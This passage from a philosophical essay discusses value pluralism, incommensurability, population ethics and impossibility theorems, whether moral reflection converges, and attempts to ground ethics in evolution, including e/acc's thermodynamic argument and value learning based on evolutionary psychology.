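The historian Isaiah Berlin rejected the idea of a single correct value without denying that some things are truly valuable. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal* (1988), he observed that values can clash even within one person, and that such a clash does not show that some are true and others false. For example, a judge sentencing a repentant thief may care about both strict justice and mercy. If she shows mercy, she gives up some justice, but she need not conclude that justice is worthless. In *A Philosophical Self-Portrait* (1996), Berlin concluded that if ultimate values such as liberty, equality, justice and mercy are incompatible, nobody can even conceive of a perfect world that combines them all.

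A hedonist can reply that justice and mercy are only means to pleasure, so the judge faces a practical problem rather than a conflict of final values. Berlin's examples will therefore persuade only people who already think that several things matter for their own sake.

A conflict between values does not rule out a best compromise. A family cannot spend the same week at the sea and in the mountains, but one way of dividing its holiday may still be best. If a unit of liberty were worth exactly two units of equality, a planner could add them up and choose the highest total, even though no possible future would contain the most of both. Berlin's argument rules out optimisation altogether only if there is no correct rate of exchange between such values.

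Only some conflicts between values come from earthly limits such as scarce resources. First Things' *The One and the Many*, an essay critical of Berlin, notes that he occasionally called the perfect society incoherent only "in terrestrial terms", but usually wrote as if the problem would arise in heaven too. A government with a fixed budget has to choose between hospitals and concert halls, but a much richer civilisation could build plenty of both. Mercy and strict justice would still conflict there, because mercy consists partly in giving an offender less punishment than strict justice demands.

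### Futures without a ranking

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that there is sometimes no correct rate of exchange between values. One of his examples is a choice between a career as a lawyer and a career as a clarinettist. Suppose a graduate has thought hard about both and judges neither better than the other. If they were equally good, the legal career with an extra £500 a year would be better than the musical one. But she does not think the extra £500 would make it better. So the two careers are not equally good, although neither is better.

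The philosopher Ruth Chang calls this the small-improvement argument, and it is a problem for any value function. If a function *v* gives neither career a higher number, then *v*(law) = *v*(music). The improved legal career gets a higher number than the original, so *v*(improved law) > *v*(music). The graduate rejects that conclusion, so no assignment of numbers fits all her judgements. The same reasoning applies to someone who cares about both pleasure and fulfilled preferences and compares a galaxy of bliss with a galaxy of completed projects. If the two were exactly equal, one more second of bliss would make the first galaxy better.

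However, one career may be better, or the two may be exactly equal, without her being able to tell. Chang replies with a simpler case, in which someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and judges which tastes better to her. She seems to have all the information she needs, yet she may still find that neither tastes better, and that this would remain so if the tea were slightly more fragrant. John Broome, an economist and philosopher, suggests that "better than" is vague, like "bald". On his account, the comparison can be made precise in several ways, some of which put law ahead and others music, and no fact makes one of them the right way.

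Chang thinks the careers are still comparable. She asks readers to compare Mozart's creativity with that of a very bad sculptor, and Mozart is clearly more creative. She then imagines the sculptor improving in small steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. Chang thinks that no small step could turn two comparable artists into incomparable ones, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. If neither is better and they are not equal, they stand in a fourth relation, which she calls being "on a par". Many philosophers distrust this argument because it has the same form as the paradox in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap. A planner who accepts parity still cannot write down a value function that gives each option a number, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

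An incomplete ranking creates a problem for choices made in sequence. Suppose the graduate has an offer of the improved legal career. She exchanges it for the musical career, which is not worse, and later exchanges that for the original legal career, which is not worse either. She has lost £500 a year through two exchanges that each seemed permissible. She can avoid this by remembering what she has turned down and refusing to end up with anything worse. This rule prevents such losses, but it does not tell her which career to choose.

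### Adding people to the future

Even someone who measures each life's welfare with a single number faces conflicts when the number of people can change. Parfit presented the best-known conflict in *Reasons and Persons*. The figures below are invented, and a life at zero is neither worth living nor worth avoiding.

| Step | Population | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
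| Add people | The same 10 at 100, and 10 more at 50 | 1,500 | 75 |
| Make everyone equal | 20 people at 80 | 1,600 | 80 |
| Add people | The same 20 at 80, and 20 more at 40 | 2,400 | 60 |
| Make everyone equal | 40 people at 64 | 2,560 | 64 |

Suppose ten people each have a welfare of 100, and ten more people join them with lower welfare but lives worth living. Nobody loses anything, so it seems that this cannot make the world worse. Changing everyone's welfare to 80 then raises both the total and the average and removes the inequality, so it seems to make the world better. The population of 20 at 80 therefore appears better than the original 10 at 100.

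The same two steps can be repeated. Each round doubles the population and multiplies everyone's welfare by 0.8. After 21 rounds there are about 21 million people, each with a welfare of about 0.9, and total welfare has risen from 1,000 to about 19 million. If every step was an improvement, this population with lives barely worth living is better than ten people with excellent lives. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion.

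People have tried to stop the sequence in different places. A planner who maximises average welfare rejects the first addition, because it lowers the average from 100 to 75. But if she has to add someone, she would rather add one miserable person at −10, which leaves the average at 90, than ten people at 50 who are glad to be alive. Other planners count how far each added person's welfare is above or below a critical level, such as 60. By that measure, adding ten people at 50 lowers the total by 100 points and adding one person at −30 lowers it by 90, so they too prefer to add the miserable person.

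Someone with an incomplete ranking can say that the larger population is neither better nor worse than the original ten, nor equally good. Each equalising step is still an improvement, but a series of rounds that each produce a population no worse than the last can end with one worse than the first, as the graduate's exchanges showed. Parfit found an answer like this attractive. Larry Temkin, in *Rethinking the Good* (2012), takes seriously the possibility that "better than" is not transitive, so that one population can be better than a second, and the second better than a third, without the first being better than the third. No value function can represent such a pattern. Supporters of total welfare, including Huemer, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and argue that intuitions about enormous populations are unreliable.

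The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has shown that no new formula will satisfy everyone. He proved several impossibility theorems, one of which appears in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011). In rough terms, it concerns these conditions:

- If two populations are the same size, the first is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the second, then the first is better.
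- If enough people rise from very low to very high welfare, their gain outweighs a slight loss to one person.
- Bringing many badly off people up to almost the level of one better-off person can justify a slight loss to her.
- Some additions of suffering people are bad enough that adding people with lives worth living, however many, is at least as good.
- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

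Each condition seems very hard to deny, and no transitive ranking satisfies all of them. Maximising total welfare violates the last condition, because enough barely good lives outweigh any number of terrible ones. Maximising average welfare violates the fourth. The theorem does not assume a complete ranking, so declining to compare some populations does not by itself avoid it. It also does not use the premise that adding happy people never makes things worse, which many philosophers reject when they first see where Parfit's steps lead.

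Teruji Thomas, in *Some Possibilities in Population Axiology* (2018), points out that this proof assumes that a finite series of slight reductions in welfare can lead from an excellent life to one barely worth living. Someone who thinks that certain goods are worth more than any quantity of lesser ones can reject this assumption, but must then accept a sharp drop in value somewhere in the series.

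A realist can accept Arrhenius's theorem and conclude that at least one of its conditions is false. But the correct ranking of populations, whatever it is, will then conflict with at least one of people's firmest judgements and seem badly wrong to them.

### Whether reflection has one end point

Whether everyone would agree on a value after enough thought is a separate question from whether any value is correct, according to *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong. Some antirealists follow Kant and expect all people to accept the same principles after proper reflection. Some realists expect people to disagree forever, even though they think one side is right.

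Michael Smith, who took the spread of agreement about slavery as a sign of moral truth, thinks that fully rational people would want the same things. David Sobel questioned this in *Do the Desires of Rational Agents Converge?* (1999). Full information and coherence can correct a person's desires, but it is not obvious that they would make those desires match anyone else's. Two people who know everything about solitude may still differ over whether to live alone. Sobel defends subjectivism and does not think it needs convergence. In his view, two people with different concerns, such as Street's coherent Caligula and one of his victims, can have different reasons without either being wrong.

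Even one person's idealised preferences may not be well defined. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel considers what it would take to compare very different lives by experiencing each one. Part of the experience of living in an Amish community may be not knowing what other lives are like. An adviser who had sampled every life could not have that experience while remembering the rest. She could try the lives one at a time and forget each before the next, but she would have to remember them all to choose. Her reaction might then depend on the order in which the memories returned.

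In *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021), Carlsmith is sympathetic to the view that idealised preferences determine what a person should value, but thinks it has serious gaps. There are many ways to idealise someone. One version of a woman might spend a thousand years in monasteries and another might spend them in philosophy seminars, and the two might give her incompatible advice. She cannot choose the version with the right values, because on this view the idealisation is meant to determine which values are right. Her present attitudes may not favour either adviser. Carlsmith suggests that people in this position must partly decide what to become, and that it is a mistake to treat their values as something they only need to discover.

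The 2026 LessWrong essay *Are there Multiple Moral Endpoints?* applies the same worry to whole civilisations. It defines a moral end point as a position from which, by its own standards, no further progress is possible. Experience rules out some positions. If markets solve a problem better than the alternatives, societies that pay attention will eventually use them, and the essay gives the example of the Chinese government advising Cuba to adopt market reforms. Beliefs must also be consistent with each other. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi thought that people are naturally bad and that ritual improves them, and it is also coherent to think that people are naturally good and that ritual spoils them. But it makes little sense to think that people are naturally good and that ritual should overrule their nature.

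If brilliant defenders of ritual and of natural impulse could each examine everything and see no reason to change, reflection would have at least two end points. In the essay's starkest example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might conclude that the universe should contain no life at all, while someone who thinks life's joys outweigh its sorrows would want it full of flourishing beings. More evidence about how much joy and suffering there is would not obviously make them agree.

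But a position can be stable for bad reasons. The essay allows that a confused view might last if the confusion also affected how its holders correct their mistakes. For example, a cult that forbids its members to read critics is stable by its own standards. So finding several stable positions does not show that they are equally justified, and a realist can say that all but one are errors. The realist then has to explain how people who have already considered every argument could discover their error.

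Whether any two people would still disagree after such reflection is an empirical question. *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?* divides it into smaller ones, including whether arguments can radically change people's values in ways they endorse, whether some series of arguments would bring everyone to the same view, and whether only one series would. If one series of good arguments would turn everyone into utilitarians and another would turn everyone into followers of Kant, people could reach complete agreement either way, but the view they agreed on would mostly depend on which arguments they had heard first.

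### The dilemma about convergence

MacAskill and Moorhouse, in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, argue that people are unlikely to agree on the best future and pursue it whether or not realism is true. They assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Unless people with different values strike a bargain, a near-best future requires most of those with power to accept almost exactly the correct view and to want to act on it.
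2. If realism is true, the correct view probably lies far from what people want now.
3. Learning the correct view may motivate people by itself or it may not. If it does, they can avoid learning it. If it does not, they can learn it and carry on as before.
4. If realism is false, a view can be correct only relative to someone's preferences. People's present preferences conflict, so a society cannot converge on all of them.
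5. Their idealised preferences would agree if there were one objectively correct way to idealise. But people who doubt objective moral standards have little reason to believe in an objective standard for idealising.
6. If each person idealises in their own way, too much remains open for them all to reach the same view.

Forethought calls the open questions in the last step "free parameters". Suppose two antirealists both become classical utilitarians and agree to fill the universe with pleasure. They must still decide what counts as pleasure, which of the countless possible experiences are best, and what kinds of mind should have them. People who are not hedonists must also decide which other goods matter, how to trade them off, and how quickly extra amounts of each lose value. The method of reflection involves further choices, such as how much weight to give intuitions against simplicity,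 and how far to depart from one's starting point.

Small chances of disagreement add up. If two people have a 90 per cent chance of agreeing on each of 20 independent questions, the chance that they agree on all of them is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. With a 99 per cent chance on each, it is about 82 per cent. The argument therefore depends on how many free parameters there are, how strongly people's answers are correlated, and how much is lost when they differ slightly. Forethought compares reflection to a walk in which two people who leave the same spot are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. The comparison leaves out the possibility that reflection leads people from different starting points to the same view, as the slope of a valley can lead walkers to the same river.

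#### If realism is true

Enoch's answer to Mackie makes the realist's position here more awkward. Enoch attributes much moral disagreement to people's resistance to moral views that would require great sacrifices of them. If that is why so few people accept Singer's and Unger's conclusions about famine relief, people will probably resist other demanding truths too. Arrhenius's theorem is another reason to expect the correct view to be unwelcome, since any ranking of populations will conflict with something that people firmly believe.

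A defender of convergence can reply that sacrifice becomes easier as people grow richer. Someone with a billion times today's average income could give nearly all of it away and still live in luxury. Forethought grants that this has some force but doubts that wealth will make people altruistic. It estimates that billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Some selfish wishes also grow with wealth, such as a wish to own more galaxies than a rival.

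A better reply for the defender is that the correct view need not be far from what people want. If Hewitt is right that goodness is a quality of pleasant experience, then people who feel a great pleasure experience its value directly and are already drawn to it. Forethought accepts that such a theory would make convergence more plausible, and thinks the theory has some merit. But the best experiences might be possible only for minds very unlike ours, just as no bat can know what it is like to be human. People would then have to create such minds for the sake of beings other than themselves, and people who want pleasure for themselves may not want to do that.

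#### If realism is false

Forethought's argument against convergence under antirealism applies mainly to subjectivism. Kantian constructivists think that certain principles follow from the standpoint of any agent who acts for reasons. If they are right, reflection could lead everyone to these principles even if there are no independent moral facts. They would still have to show that the principles settle what to optimise for. A ban on deception and coercion, for example, does not determine whether to fill a galaxy with bliss or with completed projects.

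Some of the parameters are also less open to choice than they seem. Once two hedonists agree on what pleasure is and which physical systems feel it, how to produce it most efficiently is an engineering question that evidence can settle. It is harder to settle which experiences are *best*. Hewitt would say that the experiences themselves reveal the answer, but antirealists cannot appeal to any such objective quality.

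Many antirealists hope that shared human preferences will lead to agreement. Most people want friendship, health and freedom from pain, so their views might stay close together as they reflect. Forethought replies that these preferences are much too vague to single out one future among an astronomical number, so two people relying on them would be very unlikely to choose the same one. It concludes that agreement limited to humans is less likely than many suppose. If something about value or the arguments for it draws very different minds to the same view, aliens and artificial minds might come to share that view too. If nothing does, humans will disagree with one another as well.

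This conclusion is too strong if human preferences are more specific than Forethought believes, or if a near-best future is easier to reach. Someone who thinks that any world of healthy, free and happy people is almost as good as possible needs only enough agreement from others to rule out the bad futures. However, she would be giving up the search for the most valuable future, and many people who share her hopes may be just as reluctant to follow an idealised version of themselves. Forethought gives the example of a man choosing his partner's birthday present. He may suspect that after ages of ethical reflection he would see no reason to favour her over a stranger and would spend the money differently, but he will probably still buy the present.

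## Taking what evolution favours as the goal

Several writers have argued that people ought to promote whatever natural selection promotes, which they have taken to be survival, descendants, complexity or growth. Selection might seem to supply a standard that does not depend on anyone's opinion, which would be useful if reflection will not bring everyone to one view of the good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* warns that there is no simple way to get from explaining moral beliefs by evolution to justifying them. Herbert Spencer, the Victorian philosopher who coined the phrase "survival of the fittest", thought he had found a simple way to do this.

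### Spencer and progress

Spencer believed that everything evolves from the simple and uniform to the complex and varied. *The Biological Sciences Can Act as a Ground for Ethics* (Ruse, 2009) quotes him applying this law to the Earth, living things, governments, languages and art. In *The Data of Ethics* (1879), Spencer also applied it to conduct. The Spectator's review of the book in February 1880 reported his claim that the conduct people call good is more evolved than the conduct they call bad.

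He was also a hedonist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Ethics*, he equated moral good with pleasure and thought that evolution leads towards universal happiness, so people who want happiness have reason to support evolution. In this version of the argument, evolution is a means to pleasure, so the argument works only if evolution produces happiness. That is doubtful, since most animals have far more young than can survive, and many starve or are eaten.

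Spencer opposed the Poor Law, which gave public relief to the destitute, because he thought it encouraged "the reckless and incompetent" to multiply and so created more misery later. Others drew very different policies from evolution. The biologist Julian Huxley wanted scientists to plan society and admired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a huge government programme of dams. Another biologist, E. O. Wilson, wanted to save the rainforests.

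Ruse thinks all three believed that evolution progresses from the worthless to the valuable, and concluded that people should keep that progress going. Wilson pointed out that over the last billion years animals as a whole have gained larger bodies, more complex brains and more control over their surroundings. Ruse replies that biology gives no reason to measure success by these traits. The AIDS virus is doing much better than the gorilla, but nobody thinks it is superior. Selection also does not always favour complexity. The ancestors of tapeworms had a gut, but tapeworms lost it because they can absorb food through their skin.

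### The "will of the universe"

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a recent movement that wants technology and markets to grow as fast as possible. One of its founders is the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who writes under the name Beff Jezos. As Jezos, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, he starts from physics instead of biology. His reasoning is roughly this:

1. The universe strongly favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy, which is energy available to do work, and turn it into entropy, which is roughly a measure of how far energy has spread out.
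2. Living things do this, and intelligent beings and capitalist economies do it better.
3. People should therefore help the process along.

Jezos describes this as following the "will of the universe". In practice it means free markets and little regulation of new technology. It does not necessarily mean more humans, because he has no special loyalty to biological life and expects that intelligence will need other materials to spread to the stars.

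Jezos's case against regulation uses a theorem from the statistician Ronald Fisher, which relates the growth of average fitness to how much fitness varies. Suppose half of a population leaves 1 offspring each, the other half leaves 1.2, and offspring reproduce at the same rate as their parents. The average is 1.1. In the next generation the fitter type makes up about 55 per cent of the population, so the average rises to about 1.109. If everyone had left 1.1, selection would not have raised the average. Jezos infers that central control, which tends to make things uniform, slows improvement. But the theorem concerns variation in fitness, and many kinds of variety in an economy may be unrelated to fitness. The theorem also does not show that higher fitness is better in any other sense.

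Jezos adds that nobody need worry about highly intelligent "zombies" that lack consciousness, because conscious minds will outcompete them. He gives little support for this prediction, and his need for it is awkward for his position. If zombies grew faster, following the will of the universe would mean filling it with them. An accelerationist who objected to that would be valuing consciousness for its own sake, regardless of which minds grew faster.

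### A forecast and an explanation

The economist Robin Hanson makes a similar-sounding claim in *On Evolved Values*, but his is a prediction. He observes that selection favours creatures that behave as if they wanted many descendants and had accurate beliefs about how to get them. Humans behave this way only roughly, through a jumble of habits and desires. For example, a taste for sweet food helps where sugar is scarce but does harm where it is plentiful, whereas someone who wanted descendants would change their diet to suit the place. Hanson therefore expects that after enough further evolution, our descendants, biological or artificial, will know that they value having descendants and will plan accordingly. He finds this one of the most disturbing predictions he knows.

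Hanson does not infer from this that anyone ought to value descendants. He says that people may decide they do not much care about winning the evolutionary game, as long as they accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. He asks altruists, who may reproduce less because they help civilisation now, whether civilisation is better off with more such acts today and fewer in the future. The question will trouble altruists because they already value such acts, so it appeals to their values rather than to what evolution favours. Hanson also rejects a world government that would stop evolution, because he expects a static civilisation to rot. He presents this as his own judgement about what is worth having.

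Turning the forecast into a goal requires the further claim that people should value whatever their distant descendants will value. This is hard to believe. Predicting that everyone will one day speak the same language does not show that it is the best language.

Ruse's title refers to a ground for ethics, by which he means a cause. He thinks selection gave humans a moral sense because cooperation helped them reproduce. In his view, the belief that morality is objective is part of the same adaptation, since people who thought morality was merely a feeling would stop obeying it. He compares moral rules to the baseball rule that a side's turn ends after three outs, which has no higher authority behind it. Ruse can explain why a mother feels that she ought to look after her children, but he denies that any further fact justifies the feeling. So he cannot claim that a planner ought to maximise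 fitness. A later section discusses whether explanations like his undermine moral beliefs.

### Hume and Moore

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morality go from what *is* to what *ought* to be without explaining how. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds the same problem in Spencer, who needs a premise such as "people ought to let selection take its course" to conclude that they ought to leave a sick, old and poor man to starve.

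Every argument for a moral conclusion needs a premise of this kind. According to the encyclopedia, Darwin, who treated happiness as part of the general good, also needs one to get from the unhappiness of a starving child's parents to a duty to feed the child. "People ought to relieve unhappiness" would do. Hume's point therefore applies to evolutionary ethics no more than to other moral theories, but it makes people state and defend their premise. Most people find Darwin's premise plausible even if they know nothing about biology. Spencer's premise needs another idea to make it appealing, and in his own writings that idea is that evolution leads to happiness.

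Wilson did not think the gap between "is" and "ought" was a problem. According to Ruse, he replied that scientists often move from one kind of talk to another. Physicists start with molecules bouncing around a chamber and end with pressure and temperature, and nobody calls this a fallacy. Wilson thought the step from "humans need the forests" to "we ought to preserve the forests" was no more unusual. However, physicists have a tested theory that connects the motion of molecules with temperature. Wilson's step also needs a connecting premise, presumably that people ought to preserve what humans need. Many people would accept that premise, but it makes human needs the standard, so the argument no longer relies on selection.

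In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore directed his objection at Spencer, among others. His question about pleasure applies equally to evolution, since people can sensibly ask whether more evolved conduct is good. Defining "good" as "more evolved" would also undermine Spencer's optimism about evolution, because "evolution leads to what is good" would mean only that evolution leads to what is more evolved.

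The usual reply is that Moore's test would rule out identities that are true. In 1700, someone who knew what "water" meant could still have wondered whether water was made of hydrogen and oxygen. "Water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same stuff, and "good" and "favoured by selection" might be related in the same way. In *Neo Social Darwinism*, Hanson similarly objects that the charge of a naturalistic fallacy, Moore's name for the mistake, counts equally against every concrete claim about where moral value lies.

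The reply succeeds against Moore's argument about meaning, but the claim that goodness is fitness still needs evidence. Chemists could point to samples of water, show that they consisted of H2O, and explain why water boils and freezes as it does. Someone who identifies goodness with fitness would have to start from clear examples of good and bad things and show that fitness accounts for them. It accounts for some, such as parents' care for their children, but does badly with others. A man who fathers many children by rape may have high fitness, and a woman who devotes her life to orphans and has no children of her own may have none. The evolutionist can insist that people are wrong about these cases, but then the comparison with water no longer helps, because chemists started by accepting that rivers and lakes contained water.

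### Huxley on resisting nature

Thomas Henry Huxley, Julian's grandfather and a prominent defender of Darwin, thought people should often do the opposite of what selection favours. In his lecture *Evolution and Ethics* (1893), he called the struggle for existence part of the "cosmic process" and argued that a society improves by restraining it, for example by caring for sick and weak people, many of whom would die in a state of nature. He later compared society to a garden, in which a gardener protects plants that the local weeds would otherwise soon overrun.

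He also denied that nature can serve as a guide. The Internet Encyclopedia quotes his remark that thieves and murderers follow nature just as much as philanthropists do. Evolution may explain how people came to have both good and bad tendencies, but it gives no new reason to prefer the good ones.

This remark is easier to defend than the advice to resist. As Huxley knew, the gardener is also a product of evolution, and selection has favoured affection and fairness as well as violence. A rule of opposing whatever selection favours would require parents to neglect their children. A gardener needs to know which plants are worth growing, and she can't learn that by either following nature or opposing it.

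### The disputed physics

Jezos could say that his argument rests on physics, which is more fundamental than biology. It relies on Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter driven by an outside source of energy tends to arrange itself in ways that absorb and dissipate that energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on LessWrong, accepts England's mathematics but disputes the conclusions e/acc draws from it.

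England built on a result by the physicist Gavin Crooks, which compares a process with the same process run backwards. In simplified notation:

*P*(forwards) ÷ *P*(backwards) = e^*S*

Here *S* is the entropy that the forward process releases into its surroundings, in suitable units. When billiard balls roll to a halt, friction turns their motion into heat. The heat could in principle set them rolling again, but *S* is so large that nobody will ever see it happen.

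England extended the result to compare two possible end states of a system. A state is more likely if the processes leading to it dissipate more energy on average, which is the part e/acc emphasises. But three other things matter: how close the state is to thermal equilibrium, how easily the system could go back to where it started, and how much the dissipation varies between different paths to the same state. Any of these can outweigh the average dissipation. Scientists usually have to study the chemistry of the particular system to find out which factor dominates, and the general formula then adds little.

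The essay uses a thought experiment in which a tree and its soil are sealed off so that only light and heat can pass. The tree absorbs sunlight, stores some of the energy as sugar, and eventually releases it as heat. Bare soil would turn much the same sunlight into heat directly, so dissipation gives the tree no clear advantage, and the tree will one day die and rot. The same applies to whole planets. Mercury is much smaller than the Earth but closer to the Sun. By the essay's figures, it receives between about two thirds and one and a half times as much solar energy in total as the Earth, and it dissipates this energy without any life.

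England's result does not apply to the universe as a whole, because it assumes that something outside the system supplies energy, and nobody knows of anything outside the universe that does. Life would also be a poor way to produce entropy, if that were the aim. Supermassive black holes contain more than 10²⁰ times as much entropy as all the stars in the observable universe. Feeding a pile of nutrients to bacteria would produce far less entropy than throwing it into a black hole.

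Jezos would presumably not want to throw civilisation into a black hole, even though doing so would increase entropy. He describes the physics as turning free energy into entropy, but the goal as turning it into "utility". Utility is something people value, and thermodynamics does not imply that the universe tends towards it. The essay also notes that a passenger who falls out of an aeroplane cannot choose whether to obey gravity. Similarly, if intelligence were certain to fill the universe, it would not need the accelerationists' help. If that outcome is not certain, people still have to decide whether they want it.

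### What selection favours is not one thing

Someone who accepts, despite these objections, that people ought to promote what selection favours still has to say what selection favours. An annual plant, for example, might come in two types. Type A leaves 3 offspring in a wet year and 0.5 on average in a dry one, while type B leaves 1.4 in any year. Wet and dry years are equally likely, all the plants share the same weather, and there is room for them all.

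| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Average offspring per year | 1.75 | 1.4 |
| Expected multiple after ten years | 1.75¹⁰ ≈ 269 | 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 29 |
| Multiple after five wet and five dry years | 3⁵ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 7.6 | 29 |
| Chance of having grown more after ten years | 38% | 62% |

A is much fitter than B by expected numbers, largely because of a few very lucky decades. Ten wet years in a row happen in only one decade in 1,024 on average, but they multiply A's numbers by 59,049 and so contribute about 58 of its expected 269-fold growth. A needs at least six wet years out of ten to beat B over a decade. Over a century it needs at least 58 out of 100, which has a chance of only about 7 per cent. A's expected lead grows over longer periods, but so does the probability that B is ahead.

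The result also depends on whether the plants share their weather. If type A were spread over thousands of valleys with independent rainfall, about half its members would have a good year every year. Its population would then multiply by about 1.75 each year and soon outnumber B's. Hanson acknowledges that evolved creatures may treat shared and separate risks differently, but he regards this as a detail. It may be a detail in a forecast, but it can determine whether someone choosing a goal should stake everything on a single gamble. When the plants share their weather, type A's strategy maximises expected descendants, but type B is more likely to prevail.

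Econlib's *Sermons from Evolutionary Biologists* reviews a book by the biologists Heather Heying and Bret Weinstein, who hold that fitness is often about reproduction but always about persistence, and that extinction is the real failure. On this view, a small lineage that lasts a million years does better than a huge one that dies out after a thousand, though a planner who cared about total numbers might prefer the huge one.

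#### Genes, organisms and groups

It also matters whether we count the success of genes or of animals, because genes can spread even when they harm the animals that carry them. Some male mice carry a cluster of genes that disables sperm without it, so nearly all their offspring inherit the cluster. But mice with two copies often die before birth or are sterile.

Whether we count genes or organisms can also change whether a person's choice is a gain or a loss. On average, a woman shares half of her genes by descent with her child and a quarter with her full sister's child. If she gives up having one child so that her sister can raise three more, she has one fewer descendant but a net gain in copies of her genes, because she loses half a genome's worth and gains three quarters.

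Selection can also act between groups. The Internet Encyclopedia mentions Maximilian Kolbe, a Polish priest who gave his life in a concentration camp to save a fellow prisoner. He gained no descendants by it and, as far as anyone knows, saved no relative. But a group whose members are willing to make such sacrifices may outlast other groups. Biologists disagree about how much selection between groups has mattered, and Ruse is doubtful. *Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* summarises Hanson's view that selection between cultures produces more adaptive change than selection within them. Selection within a group can also favour behaviour that harms the group. For example, families that overgraze the common pasture may raise more children than their neighbours until the pasture fails and the whole village starves.

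Hanson doubts that the unit of selection makes much difference to his forecast, because a person, or a whole community that reproduces together with its customs, will still tend to favour its own reproduction. But people who adopt fitness as a goal need to know whose reproduction to favour when the units conflict, and they can't learn this from biology, which only describes how well the gene, the mouse and the village each succeed.

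What selection favours also depends on conditions that people create. Hanson observes that people would evolve to gain influence over the government under a democratic world government, to win the ruler's favour under an autocrat, and to please the mobs where mobs punish deviance. Someone deciding between democracy and autocracy therefore cannot just ask which kind of person selection favours, because each system would favour a different kind. Jezos faces the same difficulty when he recommends markets over planning. He can argue that market societies would outcompete planned ones, but this would not hold in a world where planners had already abolished markets.

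### Advice for people who want to last

Hanson's version of evolutionary ethics avoids most of these problems. His paper *Neo Social Darwinism* argues that anyone who wants to promote something long after their death will need to support things that can survive until then, and so should study natural selection, the main account of what survives. Hanson's *The Biggest Innovations Are Adaptive* adds that nobody can promote a goal in the far future unless some creatures still hold it then, and that those creatures must be adaptive enough to exist.

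This is good advice, and it involves no fallacy, because the "must" depends on the "if", as in telling someone that she must leave by half past eight if she wants to catch the nine o'clock train. Hanson accepts that the advice leaves people's ultimate ends open. He compares those who care only about the present to a drug addict who seeks pleasure now and will probably die in a few months. The comparison may move people who already care about their future, but it gives no reason to persist to someone who believes, for example, that suffering outweighs everything else and that an empty universe would be best.

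Even people who want to last need only be adaptive *enough*. Suppose a community of one million music lovers keeps its numbers steady while the other 99 million people grow by 10 per cent each generation. After 50 generations the others number about 11.6 billion, and the music lovers have fallen from 1 per cent of the population to less than 0.01 per cent. Hanson would say that they have lost influence over the future. But a million of them still play music, and they have failed only if they wanted music to dominate rather than just continue. The main danger to them is that the others will take their land, so they have reason to grow strong enough to keep it, but not to maximise their descendants.

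Hanson predicts that people who follow his advice will come to treat evolving well almost as an ultimate end, because humans are bad at telling very important means from ends. That would be a serious mistake for the music lovers. If they could survive only by giving up music, the advice to stay adaptive would no longer serve their purpose in adopting it, and they would have to decide whether they value their own survival without music.

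## Taking the preferences evolution gave us as the goal

The music lovers care about music rather than the number of their descendants. Most people likewise want sex, sweet food, status and friends rather than copies of their genes, though these wants usually led their ancestors to leave more offspring. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI researchers, gives an example in its entry on *evolutionary psychology*. People meet in a bar and go on to a hotel with a condom. The evening produces no children, and they don't regard it as a failure. A man who wanted copies of his genes would avoid condoms and donate to every sperm bank that would accept him.

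Someone can therefore reject fitness as a goal and still take evolved preferences as the goal. The results would be more attractive, since a world that satisfied these preferences would contain friendship, good food and healthy children, while a world with the most human gene copies might consist largely of cells in vats. But a defender of this goal still has to explain why evolved preferences are worth satisfying.

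### Human values as adaptations

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, an essay on LessWrong, starts from the problem that researchers who want an AI to learn and act on human values have to tell it what "human values" means. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. The essay's author finds this too loose, because nobody knows whether such a process would arrive at a single answer, and he wants a definition that comes from science.

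He defines human values as the evolved adaptations that lead humans, as social animals, to prefer some outcomes to others. For example, people like flowers, seashores, honesty and temperatures of around 75°F. Some of these preferences serve a person's own family, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that almost all of that money belongs to someone else. He thinks fairness covers every member of a society. Since trade now connects the whole world, he counts all humans as members and, to some extent, their dogs and cats.

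He does not think these preferences amount to a value function. They rank some outcomes clearly and leave others unranked. Suppose they imply only that human extinction is worse than any of the four futures in the first section's table, and that a world without disease or poverty is better than the world as it is. There are 120 ways to rank five futures without ties, and 12 of them fit these two preferences. Six of the 12 put the world without disease or poverty first, three put the world of bliss first, and three put the world of completed projects first. An AI that chose any of the 12 would count as aligned with human values by the essay's definition.

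The author is not a moral realist, and he does not try to derive an "ought" from an "is", the step Hume questioned. When he writes that people should do something, he usually means only that humans tend to judge that they should. He compares AI designers to an engineer who needs to know what her customers like in order to please them, except that their customers are all of humanity. This is a sensible approach to the engineering problem, though he admits that evolutionary psychology is still immature and that its hypotheses are much easier to propose than to test. The approach does not help determine whether people want the right things.

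### Natural goodness

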